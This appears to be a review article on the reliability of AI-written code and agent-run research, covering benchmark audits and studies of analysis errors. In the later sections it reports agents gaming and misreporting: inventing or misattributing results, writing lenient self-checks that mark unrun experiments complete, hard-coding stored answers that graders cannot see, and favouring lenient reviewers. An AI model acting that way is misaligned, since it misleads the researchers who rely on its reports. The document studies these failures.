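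Code may stay unchanged because it works, or because nobody has found its faults yet. If faults were being found later, one might expect bug fixes to make up more of the changes that do happen. The researchers found only a small difference, with bug fixes making up 35.6% of later commits (saved sets of changes) for agent code and 32.5% for human code. This check cannot detect errors that nobody ever notices. Agents may also work on parts of a project that change less often. Adjusting for each file's history removed about a quarter of the difference in how often agent and human code changed.

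Lewis, in *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, suggests that programmers may avoid code that they did not write and that no colleague feels responsible for. (Lewis gives the shares of bug fixes as 26.3% and 23%, which differ from those in the current version of the paper.) Frequent changes need not mean that code is poor, because people also change code to add features. If an analysis script runs once and is never opened again, its survival is not evidence of whether it was correct.

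Other studies of how long code survives reach different conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same team, describes two of them. In one, by Popescu and colleagues, human lines lasted longer than those of every agent. In the other, by Xia and Miller, agent code lasted about as long as human code but received more bug fixes. The team repeated its own analysis in 88 ways. Almost none of these versions showed code from developer-supervised agents changing sooner than human code, but for Devin the result depended on the method. Agent code therefore does not seem to be disposable, but these studies are poor evidence that it is correct.

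Counts of known bugs are also hard to interpret, because AI code's share of the bugs can be compared with human code's only if we know how much of all the code was AI-written. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that guesses whether a model wrote a piece of code, and linked 10.79% of the bugs in one collection and 5.56% in another to probable AI code. Without that overall share, these figures could mean that AI code is better or worse than human code. The detector is also doubtful, because it found less and less AI code between 2021 and 2025, when the use of AI was growing quickly.

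### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator. The top agent in the SWE-ABS study passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks and the stronger tests on 311, so its failure rate was 21% by the original tests and 38% by the stronger ones. Of the 394 patches that passed the original tests, 21% turned out to be faulty.

| Source | Code examined | Denominator | Human comparison |
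|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Contest programs by seven models, mostly from 2024 | Failing programs only | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Patches by 30 leading agents, end of 2025 | Patches that passed the original tests | None, since the human fix is the standard |
| METR | Patches by five models, mid-2024 to September 2025 | All tasks attempted | 47 accepted human patches |
| CodeRabbit | Open-source pull requests, report of December 2025 | Pull requests of any length | 150 pull requests presumed human |
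| Rahman and colleagues | Pull requests from 2025 | Lines that projects had accepted | Human pull requests in the same projects |

Studies of survival are also affected by selection, because they include only code that a project has accepted. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues selected, maintainers accepted about 50% of the agents' pull requests and 76% of the human ones, so much of the weaker agent code was probably rejected before the comparison began. In METR's study, only the benchmark's tests filtered the agents' code. A researcher who runs whatever the model returns has no filter at all, so survival rates are likely to overstate the reliability of the code that researchers use.

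Agents score lower on harder benchmarks, but the tests in those benchmarks are not necessarily better. SWE-bench Pro requires changes averaging 107 lines across four files. At the end of 2025, the best agent on it solved 45.89% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% on the easier SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

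The studies also lag behind the models. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rates for GPT-4o and for the 2024 models in the study of crashes are now only of historical interest. Even METR's results are for models that are now several generations old.

### What the newest models score

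OpenAI's audit estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which makes a score of 80.3% hard to interpret. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention and reject valid solutions, so some of the 19.7% of patches that failed may be correct. Other tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some of its successes are doubtful too. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

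Results on private code are much lower. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, which the models could not have found on the public internet. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. In September 2026, the best result was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1. That figure is imprecise because there are only ten tasks, so one task can move it by ten points. But the low score fits the difficulty of the work, which depends on each company's own rules, much as an analysis depends on how a laboratory recorded its data.

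Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

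## How often does generated analysis code give a wrong scientific answer?

In tests from 2026, the best AI agents got about 93% of results right when they reran researchers' own code, about half when they built a biology study's analysis from a description of its methods, and under a third when they also had to choose the methods. The tests also differ in field and difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of choosing a method. But it's plausible that accuracy falls as more decisions are left to the model, because each one is another chance to make a valid choice that doesn't fit the study.

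### Rerunning researchers' own code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code behind 54 social science papers and asked for 221 specific results. The agents had to match what the researchers got when they ran the same code by hand. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to report that.

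Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly. Its code always ran, so no crash revealed that the other 6.6% of its answers were wrong. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly and 20.1% incorrectly, and gave no answer for 17.8%. When a single wrong answer counted as failing the whole paper, Claude Code passed 78.0% of papers and Codex passed 35.8%.

Ordinary archives would be harder for the agents, because the researchers kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs. The researchers also removed titles and authors' names so that the agents could not easily recognise the papers. This seems to matter, because on the social science part of an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% with the names visible, but 88.9% and 76.5% without them.

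The same team tested whether the wording of a request could push agents into confirmatory specification search, which means trying different defensible analyses until one gives the expected result. For example, if the code gives an effect of 0.12 that is not statistically significant and the paper reports a significant 0.18, an agent told to match the paper could drop some participants or change the control variables until it gets 0.18. The researchers gave the agents the published papers, told them to explore alternative approaches, and asked for the results closest to the published ones.

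Overall accuracy did not fall. Codex's rose to 74.1% when it had both the papers and the new instructions, largely because it failed to answer only 0.5% of the tasks. But its share of wrong answers also rose, from 20.1% originally to 22.4% with the papers alone and 25.4% with both.

On the ten impossible tasks, the agents sometimes copied numbers from the paper instead of reporting that data were missing. Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 63.3% when it had the papers alone and was 70% with the instructions added, so the instructions may not have caused the drop. Codex's accuracy was 90% with the papers alone and 60% with the instructions added, so the instructions did seem to affect it. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Copying a number is also a different fault from searching through analyses, so the study is stronger evidence that agents fabricate results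 under pressure than that they search for a convenient specification.

### Writing the analysis from a plan

When the agent has to write the code itself, silent errors become much more common. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers used a published study of the same data, and its code, as the standard. In nine runs the agent proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out a statistical plan, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers supplied. The researchers judged five stages: the questions, the plan, data preparation, the statistical analysis and the written summary.

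In the early stages, reviewers rated the questions as important but only moderately original, and all nine plans named suitable statistical methods. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, one failed completely. Another crashed, and the agent's summary gave figures from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

Most of the other errors produced no warning. The analysis of how long eyes took to reach good vision should have included 5,978 eyes. In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, the agent included only 5,794. The researchers traced the missing 184 to a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly at a cut-off.

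A detailed plan mostly eliminated that error, but another appeared. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, with the reason, yet the agent kept including it. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio for initial vision came out between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. (A ratio of 1.43 means eyes starting with five more letters on the eye chart reach good vision at 1.43 times the rate.) A ratio of 1.26 is just as plausible, so only someone who read the model's formula would have found the mistake. A workflow that fixes the formula in advance would prevent this error.

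One faulty run looked better than the published analysis. The agent's code divided the follow-up period into too many intervals, giving 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how well a model predicts which eyes reach the outcome first, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same run also reversed the direction of another result, so that eyes with better initial vision appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time. The agent described this as a paradox.

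The error rate depends on what counts as wrong. Only two of the 17 written summaries contained clinically meaningful errors, but in the run-by-run results, 12 of the 17 completed analyses did not match the reference number of eyes, the reference hazard ratio or both. Many of these mismatches were harmless, because leaving out the 184 eyes barely changed the hazard ratio.

A good plan also didn't guarantee good code. The two best plans led to two of the worst analyses, although nine plans are too few to establish a pattern. The agent didn't test the assumptions behind its statistical methods until the researchers told it to, and then it did so in 17 of 18 runs. One flaw in the published analysis was that it treated two eyes of the same patient as independent, and the agent made the same mistake. These results come from one model and one data set that people had already cleaned, so messier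 data might produce more errors.

### What a single run conceals

A researcher who requests an analysis once sees only one of the answers the model might have given. To measure how much those answers vary, Cui and Alexander (2026, *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*) gave six models the same records of appointments to public bodies in a Canadian province. The models had to combine the files, find people who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates, fit a regression line and draw a chart. Each model made 80 attempts under various settings, 480 in all.

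About 85% of the attempts produced a regression, including all but one of the 240 in which the models wrote the whole program at once. About 30% failed when the models wrote it in five stages, because an error in one stage stopped all the later ones. The models could not run and correct their code, so coding agents, which can, would probably fail less often.

Most of the completed runs found no significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result. But the slope of the line varied in size and even in sign, and a few runs would have led a researcher to report a significant result. That researcher would have had a working program, a tidy table and no reason to suspect that another run would give a different answer.

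Much of the variation came from small decisions about the data. For example, a person may have two appointments with the same date in different departments. Whichever record the program sorts first becomes the original appointment, and the other counts as a reappointment, so the order changes both departments' rates. Runs also differed in whether they kept records with no department. A reader can't see either decision in the final slope. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it favour its most probable output, reduced randomness but did not make the results identical.

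This study can't give an error rate because several of the answers may be defensible. Human analysts disagree too. Cui and Alexander cite a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

Repeating an analysis reveals only errors that vary from run to run. The Moorfields study tested an agent in three modes with different degrees of autonomy. In two of them, all six runs based on the agent's own plans omitted the same 184 eyes. Comparing those runs would not have revealed the error, because they all gave the same wrong number.

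### Benchmarks that rejected correct answers

*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of the apparent model failures on SciCode, a widely used benchmark of scientific programming, came from the benchmark itself. SciCode divides research problems, mainly from physics and other natural sciences, into steps that a model must program in order. In July 2026 the leading models still scored only between 56% and 60% on the original steps.

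Specialists worked through all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make a correct program fail. One problem's reference answer had a minus sign instead of a plus. Another test required more precision than standard computer arithmetic provides. A third accepted only one of two equally valid sign conventions, without specifying which to use. The specialists removed one problem because it had no unique answer.

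On the corrected test, twelve models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58.2% to 98.3%. The share of complete problems it solved rose even more, from 23.4% to 92.2%, because a single wrongly rejected step had caused a whole problem to be marked as failed.

The 98.3% applies to short, fully specified steps that come with an expert's explanation of the science. Without that explanation, GPT-5.5 fell from 95.1% to 82.6%. In one problem, the instructions gave an unusual version of an equation, and all three models the auditors examined replaced it with the textbook version. The corrections also stated many conventions that a researcher might leave out of a real request. All the auditors were co-authors of the paper, so the corrected benchmark still needs an outside check.

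Errors in a benchmark spread to studies that use it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 81 "defective" SciCode programs, but warns that some of these programs may be correct. Artificial Analysis included SciCode in its main index of AI models in July but now uses other science tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

ScienceAgentBench, whose 102 data analysis tasks come from published papers, needed far fewer repairs. *D3-Gym* (2026) revised the instructions for nine tasks and the reference programs or results for three others. These changes typically moved scores by only one or two solved tasks, so faulty tasks don't explain most of the failures on this benchmark.

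### Longer analyses and harder decisions

Models do much worse when they must connect many steps. In the original BixBench, agents analyse biological data and report outputs such as a gene or a count of genetic variants, according to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). Its successor, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on carrying out the analyses of 20 published biology studies from the raw data, with instructions that named the tools, settings and filters to use. An output passed if it was close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning.

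GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reproducing an average of 48% of each study's outputs. Kimi K3 scored 47%, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 each scored 46%. Models did much worse on large datasets, averaging 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. Outputs one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those further away 24%. Errors accumulating with each step can't fully explain this pattern, because outputs one step away should then have passed most often.

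Some failures had little to do with science. Claude Opus 5 lost points on three studies because it saved files in the wrong format. The lowest-scoring runs often stopped early, repeated the same failed action or contained placeholder data. Wrongly configured methods were less common in these runs, probably because a run must get fairly far before it can misapply a method. As agents get better at finishing, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be silent.

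*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) also left the choice of method to the agent. Each of its 129 problems, mostly in genetics, comes with messy data and a quantity to estimate. The data are simulated, so answers can be graded against a known value, which OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains avoids the need for a subjective scoring guide. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%. OpenAI built both the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol.

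Agents on GeneBench-Pro often noticed a warning sign in the data but did not change the analysis to deal with it. That would be especially misleading in a real study, because a reader who saw the problem mentioned might assume the agent had solved it. However, the 71.3% failure rate doesn't describe routine analyses, because Li and Ho deliberately made the problems difficult and designed them so that plausible mistakes would lead to clearly different answers.

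The difficulty persists with newer models. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) asked agents to reproduce papers from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average, but reached the 90% needed for full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 12. Agents were better at building and running models than at confirming the papers' main results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model set records on a series of science evaluations, so the June and August scores above are probably too low for the best current systems.

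Few of these benchmarks separate programs that failed to run from programs that ran and were wrong.

| Source and field | Model | Tasks | Standard of correctness | Failed to run | Ran but was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues, social science | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 221 results | Manual run of the authors' code | 0% | 6.6% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, social science | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 221 results | Manual run of the authors' code | 17.8% | 20.1% |
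| *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, eye disease | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 analyses | Published analysis | 1 of 18 | 12 of 17 by number of eyes or hazard ratio |
| Cui and Alexander, public appointments | Six models | 480 attempts at one task | One human analysis | About 15% | No single right answer |
| Hu and colleagues, mainly natural sciences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 287 steps | Corrected reference answers | Not separated | 1.7% in total |
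| Koch and colleagues, biology | GPT-5.6 Sol | 138 outputs | Published outputs | Not separated | 52% in total |
| Li and Ho, genetics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 problems | Known answers in simulated data | Not separated | 71.3% in total |
| *PAPERBENCHX*, several fields | GPT-6 Astra | 93 tasks | At least 90% of the credit | Not separated | 86% in total |

### Why a correct script may not run elsewhere

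A script depends on things outside its own file, such as packages (code that other people have written), particular versions of those packages, and data in a particular folder. A correct script can fail on a colleague's computer if any of these is missing.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini for 300 small projects, including data analyses and web applications, each with a complete list of the packages it needed. They then tried to run each project on a clean machine with only the listed packages installed. Overall, 68.3% ran, including 89.2% of the Python projects but only 44.0% of the Java projects.

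Despite the study's emphasis on dependencies, missing packages caused only ten of the 95 failures. Ordinary bugs caused 50, so fixing the environment would not have made most of the failed projects work. The agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best.

One machine learning project in the study listed three packages but loaded 52. Most of that gap is harmless, because installing a package normally also installs the others it needs. But even if the agent records the exact versions of the three listed packages, a later installation may bring in different versions of the other 49.

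A change in software versions can make a correct program fail. Hu and colleagues found that seven to nine of each model's 287 SciCode steps failed in one software environment but passed in another. A version change can also alter the result without an error message. In 2019, the Python library scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest, a common prediction method, from 10 to 100. A script that relied on the default would have kept running but made different predictions.

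Code written by people has the same weaknesses. The archives that Alizadeh and colleagues used often lacked packages or referred to folders on the original author's computer. Claude Code repaired every such problem, while Codex often could not. Agents may make old code easier to run, but someone still has to check that the repairs have not altered the analysis.

### Where a wrong answer looks like a finding

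Errors are easiest to recognise in fields where theory or measurement restricts the possible answers. One SciCode problem is to calculate the lowest energy of a helium atom, and the result can be compared with a well-known value. The misplaced minus sign in SciCode's own reference answer broke a mathematical property that every correct solution must have, so a physicist could detect it without knowing the full answer. Such checks might not have caught the error when models substituted a textbook equation for the requested one, because the resulting curve could still have been smooth and physically sensible.

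Social science has fewer such constraints. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's standard methods, shared data sets and uniform tables make published results relatively easy for software to check. Their system writes code from a paper's description and compares the output with the published table, but a new study has no such table. Decisions about missing values or which people to include can change the study's result, and often either a positive or a negative effect would be plausible.

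In medicine, experts can often use existing knowledge to spot an effect in the wrong direction, but not one of the wrong size. An eye specialist would question the claim that better initial vision leads to a shorter period of good vision, but would have little reason to doubt a hazard ratio of 1.26. Prediction studies are riskier still, because an error that inflates accuracy looks like a good result, as with the concordance of 0.867.

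Genomics is perhaps the hardest case, because an analysis may search thousands of genes and the researcher hopes to find a surprising one. Kubota and colleagues describe an example that predates generated code, in which researchers published patterns of gene activity meant to guide cancer treatment. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes reconstructed the analysis and found misaligned samples and wrong labels that invalidated key conclusions. The faulty patterns had looked like discoveries, and some of the errors could have put patients at risk.

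Even people who write tests for AI can misjudge what biological data show. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined BAISBench, a benchmark of discoveries from cell data, and found that a single reference statistic could determine the answer to only 22 of its 193 questions. The paper excluded four candidate questions because the data did not support the official answer.

Agents commonly choose the wrong method in tasks across the sciences. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and Zuo, 2026) gave ten agents 90 tasks based on papers in *Nature* and related journals, and attributed 45.1% of the failures to the choice of method. Agents failed a task if they didn't match the best published performance, so a failure may reflect a weak method rather than a false result. *DISCERN* (2026), which planted defects in real data from the life sciences, found that models' strengths varied considerably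 between types of data and analysis, so a model's good record on survival analysis, for example, is weak evidence that it can be trusted with gene expression.

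## When an agent runs the whole study, do the reported results match the code?

The reported results often do not match the code. Auditors have found mismatches in 5% to 100% of agent-written papers, depending on the agent and the strictness of the check. Readers may never see the program, because one agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the findings.

### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own computational papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and specified what a successful follow-up had to contain. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and detailed instructions, including a rule that every reported number must trace to a log. It then had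 to submit a paper with its own code and logs.

GPT-6 Astra checked the files of the 135 submissions against a checklist. Only 21 submissions met every item on research integrity. GPT-6 Astra itself had written 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, had written none. None of the 21 also met all the scientists' requirements for completeness and scientific content.

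One wrong detail was enough to fail a paper. In typical cases, a paper described 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. *Beyond fabrication*, an October 2026 re-analysis by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, reports that the judge applied about 18 integrity items to each paper and that the papers failed about a fifth of all items. Even when Lee and colleagues required papers to pass only 90% of the items, the six weaker agents still had no passes.

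The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code or planned procedure, which affected 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent never did. Only two presented a number typed into the code as if the program had calculated it.

The agents had opportunities to find these faults, because the researchers set no time limit and restarted them up to five times so they could review their work. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program launched them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four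 of the planned ones had never started.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or the agent may have taken it from the wrong place. To tell these cases apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as chosen settings. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right source and judged 53 unsupported.

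Of those 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, but that figure was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another credited the proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline, the simpler method it was supposed to beat. A third presented the result from a single random seed as the average of three.

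In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed a check that searched the agent's files for each number in the paper. A misattributed number passes because it is, by definition, in the files. Long runs also produce so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by chance. When the researchers shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry somewhere.

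That 88% also makes the "four in five" estimate less certain. An invented number would probably have matched something in the files and been counted as misattributed. For example, one paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The evidence for misattribution is stronger when the match is a closely related quantity, as with the baseline's score of 0.9992. On the other hand, the six missing numbers may not be inventions, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

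### Checking where a number came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source as well as the right value. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

1. Collect the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around each one.
2. Collect the numbers in the result files that the agent's programs wrote, along with their labels. Ignore the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in the agent's own prose does not prove that an experiment produced it.
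3. For each number in the paper, find the file entries that round to it.
4. Score each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the number.
5. Repeat the scoring for ten decoys, which are the same number with its final digits slightly changed. Certify the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy.

The score for a match is:

score = shared / (√total × √context)

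Here "context" is the number of words taken from the paper, "shared" is the number of those words that also appear in the label, and "total" is the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the context has four words and the label has three, with two in common, the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45. Dividing by the total penalises long labels that would overlap with almost anything.

In one paper, a reported entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The checker certified the number because the match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high. In another paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The checker did not certify that number, and the human annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

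The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of these (92%) to the right source. It certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. Among the numbers it did not certify, the annotators could trace an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other, so the lack of certification is not evidence that a number is wrong. A certified number can also be wrong. If a faulty join had inflated a recovery rate to 58.3%, the checker could still certify that figure, because the program did produce it.

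The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two work best together. In a test on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

### What an auditor misses without the code and logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. They looked for four pitfalls: choosing favourable benchmarks, data leakage, choosing favourable metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. The systems had to find a rule for classifying sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have been in the models' training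 data.

When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, it drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the researchers hid those scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four benchmarks on the list, and its choice of metric also depended on the order in which the instructions named the metrics. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics.

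To test for leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method trained without the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of it. Its papers did not always disclose this, so a reader could mistake a high score for a result on the original data.

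The clearest fault was that the AI Scientist v2 used test scores to choose between candidate experiments. The researchers reversed the test scores of five candidates, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, although it had never chosen it before the reversal. Once a test score has been used to choose a candidate, it is no longer an independent measure of how well that candidate works.

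Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the pitfalls in a set of examples, half of which were flawed. The researchers had planted some of the flaws.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correct verdicts | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but a false alarm rate of 30% is too high to accept its verdicts automatically. If one paper in ten had a flaw, then in every thousand papers the auditor would flag about 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones.

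Papers by newer agents also score higher when reviewers see only the manuscript. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. Those were different reviewers, so access may not explain the whole drop.

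The researchers also compared the papers with the files and found that reported numbers did not match in 5% of papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% by Kimi Code (K2.5). Codex mostly wrote small pilot studies. These were often too limited to establish much, but they also gave it less to misreport.

### When the number reproduces but the method does not match

Rerunning the code can confirm a number without confirming that the agent accurately described how it got it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of work by AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve published machine learning models. AutoSOTA had released 188 repositories, each meant to contain a report, the code and the results. The auditors could not check 92 of them, usually because the data or the trained model was unavailable.

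In 28 of the other 96 repositories, the code did not match the report. The auditors reproduced the reported numbers in 33, but eight of those had reports that misdescribed the work, so only 25 passed both checks. The most common mismatch, found in ten repositories, was code that differed substantially from the stated method. Seven repositories had data leakage. One report credited better estimates of a treatment's effect to a technique that the code did not use, so its results were not evidence for that technique.

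A reported number can be correct even if auditors fail to reproduce it. In one repository, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the auditors could run only part of the program. They got an image quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and could not tell whether the full program would have produced the higher figure.

Few automated research systems release enough to fully check their reported results against the code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or the records of what the system did. With the code alone, an auditor can compare the method with its description but may be unable to tell which run produced a number, or how many other runs the agent left out of the report.

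### Satisfying a check instead of doing the task

An agent can also get a good score without doing the work that the score should measure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks. One task was to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. An agent noticed that the task's documentation gave the exact solution to one of the equations. It submitted that formula without opening the training data, and the formula's error was close to zero.

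In another task, an agent had to search for the arrangement that best corrects errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search but ran it only if someone turned on a setting that the grader never used. Otherwise, the program returned a stored answer, which the agent had probably found earlier with a real search. The agent's code comments openly described this setup, so anyone who read the code could have discovered it, but it could not be seen from the score.

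The researchers' AI judge found shortcuts or circular validation in 69% of runs, and metrics that did not fit the task in 68%. Circular validation means testing a method under conditions where it cannot fail, for example on data simulated on the assumption that the method is right. These categories are broad, and the judge recorded an average of about 16 faults per run, so the percentages probably include many minor cases.

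The most common fault, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. Asking an agent to review itself therefore helps little unless something forces it to act on the review.

An agent that consults several reviewers can also favour the most lenient one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. According to R&D World, the agents gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. On one of the papers, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds.

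### Four faults that need different remedies

A mismatch between a paper and its files says little about why it arose, but the type of fault determines what would prevent it.

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No run produced the reported result | Require a saved result for every number, and rerun the code behind it |
| Misattribution | A real result appears under the wrong description | Have a program insert numbers from labelled result files |
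| Selective reporting | The result is real, but the agent left out less favourable ones | Keep a record of every run, and withhold the test data until the end |
| Honest error | The report describes the program's output faithfully, but the program is wrong | Test the analysis itself |

Better models seem to invent results less often. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. But claims without support in the code or logs were about equally common in all eight systems. Better models may therefore make up fewer numbers but still describe experiments they planned and never ran.

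Checking which run each number came from cannot detect selective reporting, because each number does come from the run the paper names. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an example from InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Epoch AI. Agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each data set, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection their rules prohibited.

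An honest error can pass every check that compares the paper with its files. In the retracted lung trial, the published numbers matched the output of a program that had swapped the two groups. With a perfect record of where each number came from, a reader could have traced the results to the faulty program but would still have had to notice the swap.

### How much the verdict depends on the judge

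Most of the rates for whole papers come from AI judges, and a different judge can produce considerably different rates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with the same checklist. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to the files, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

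GPT-6 Astra had graded its own papers, which might explain why they came first, but Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, followed by those from Anthropic's models and then the open-weight models. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward papers by other Anthropic models, but with only 30 papers this could be chance.

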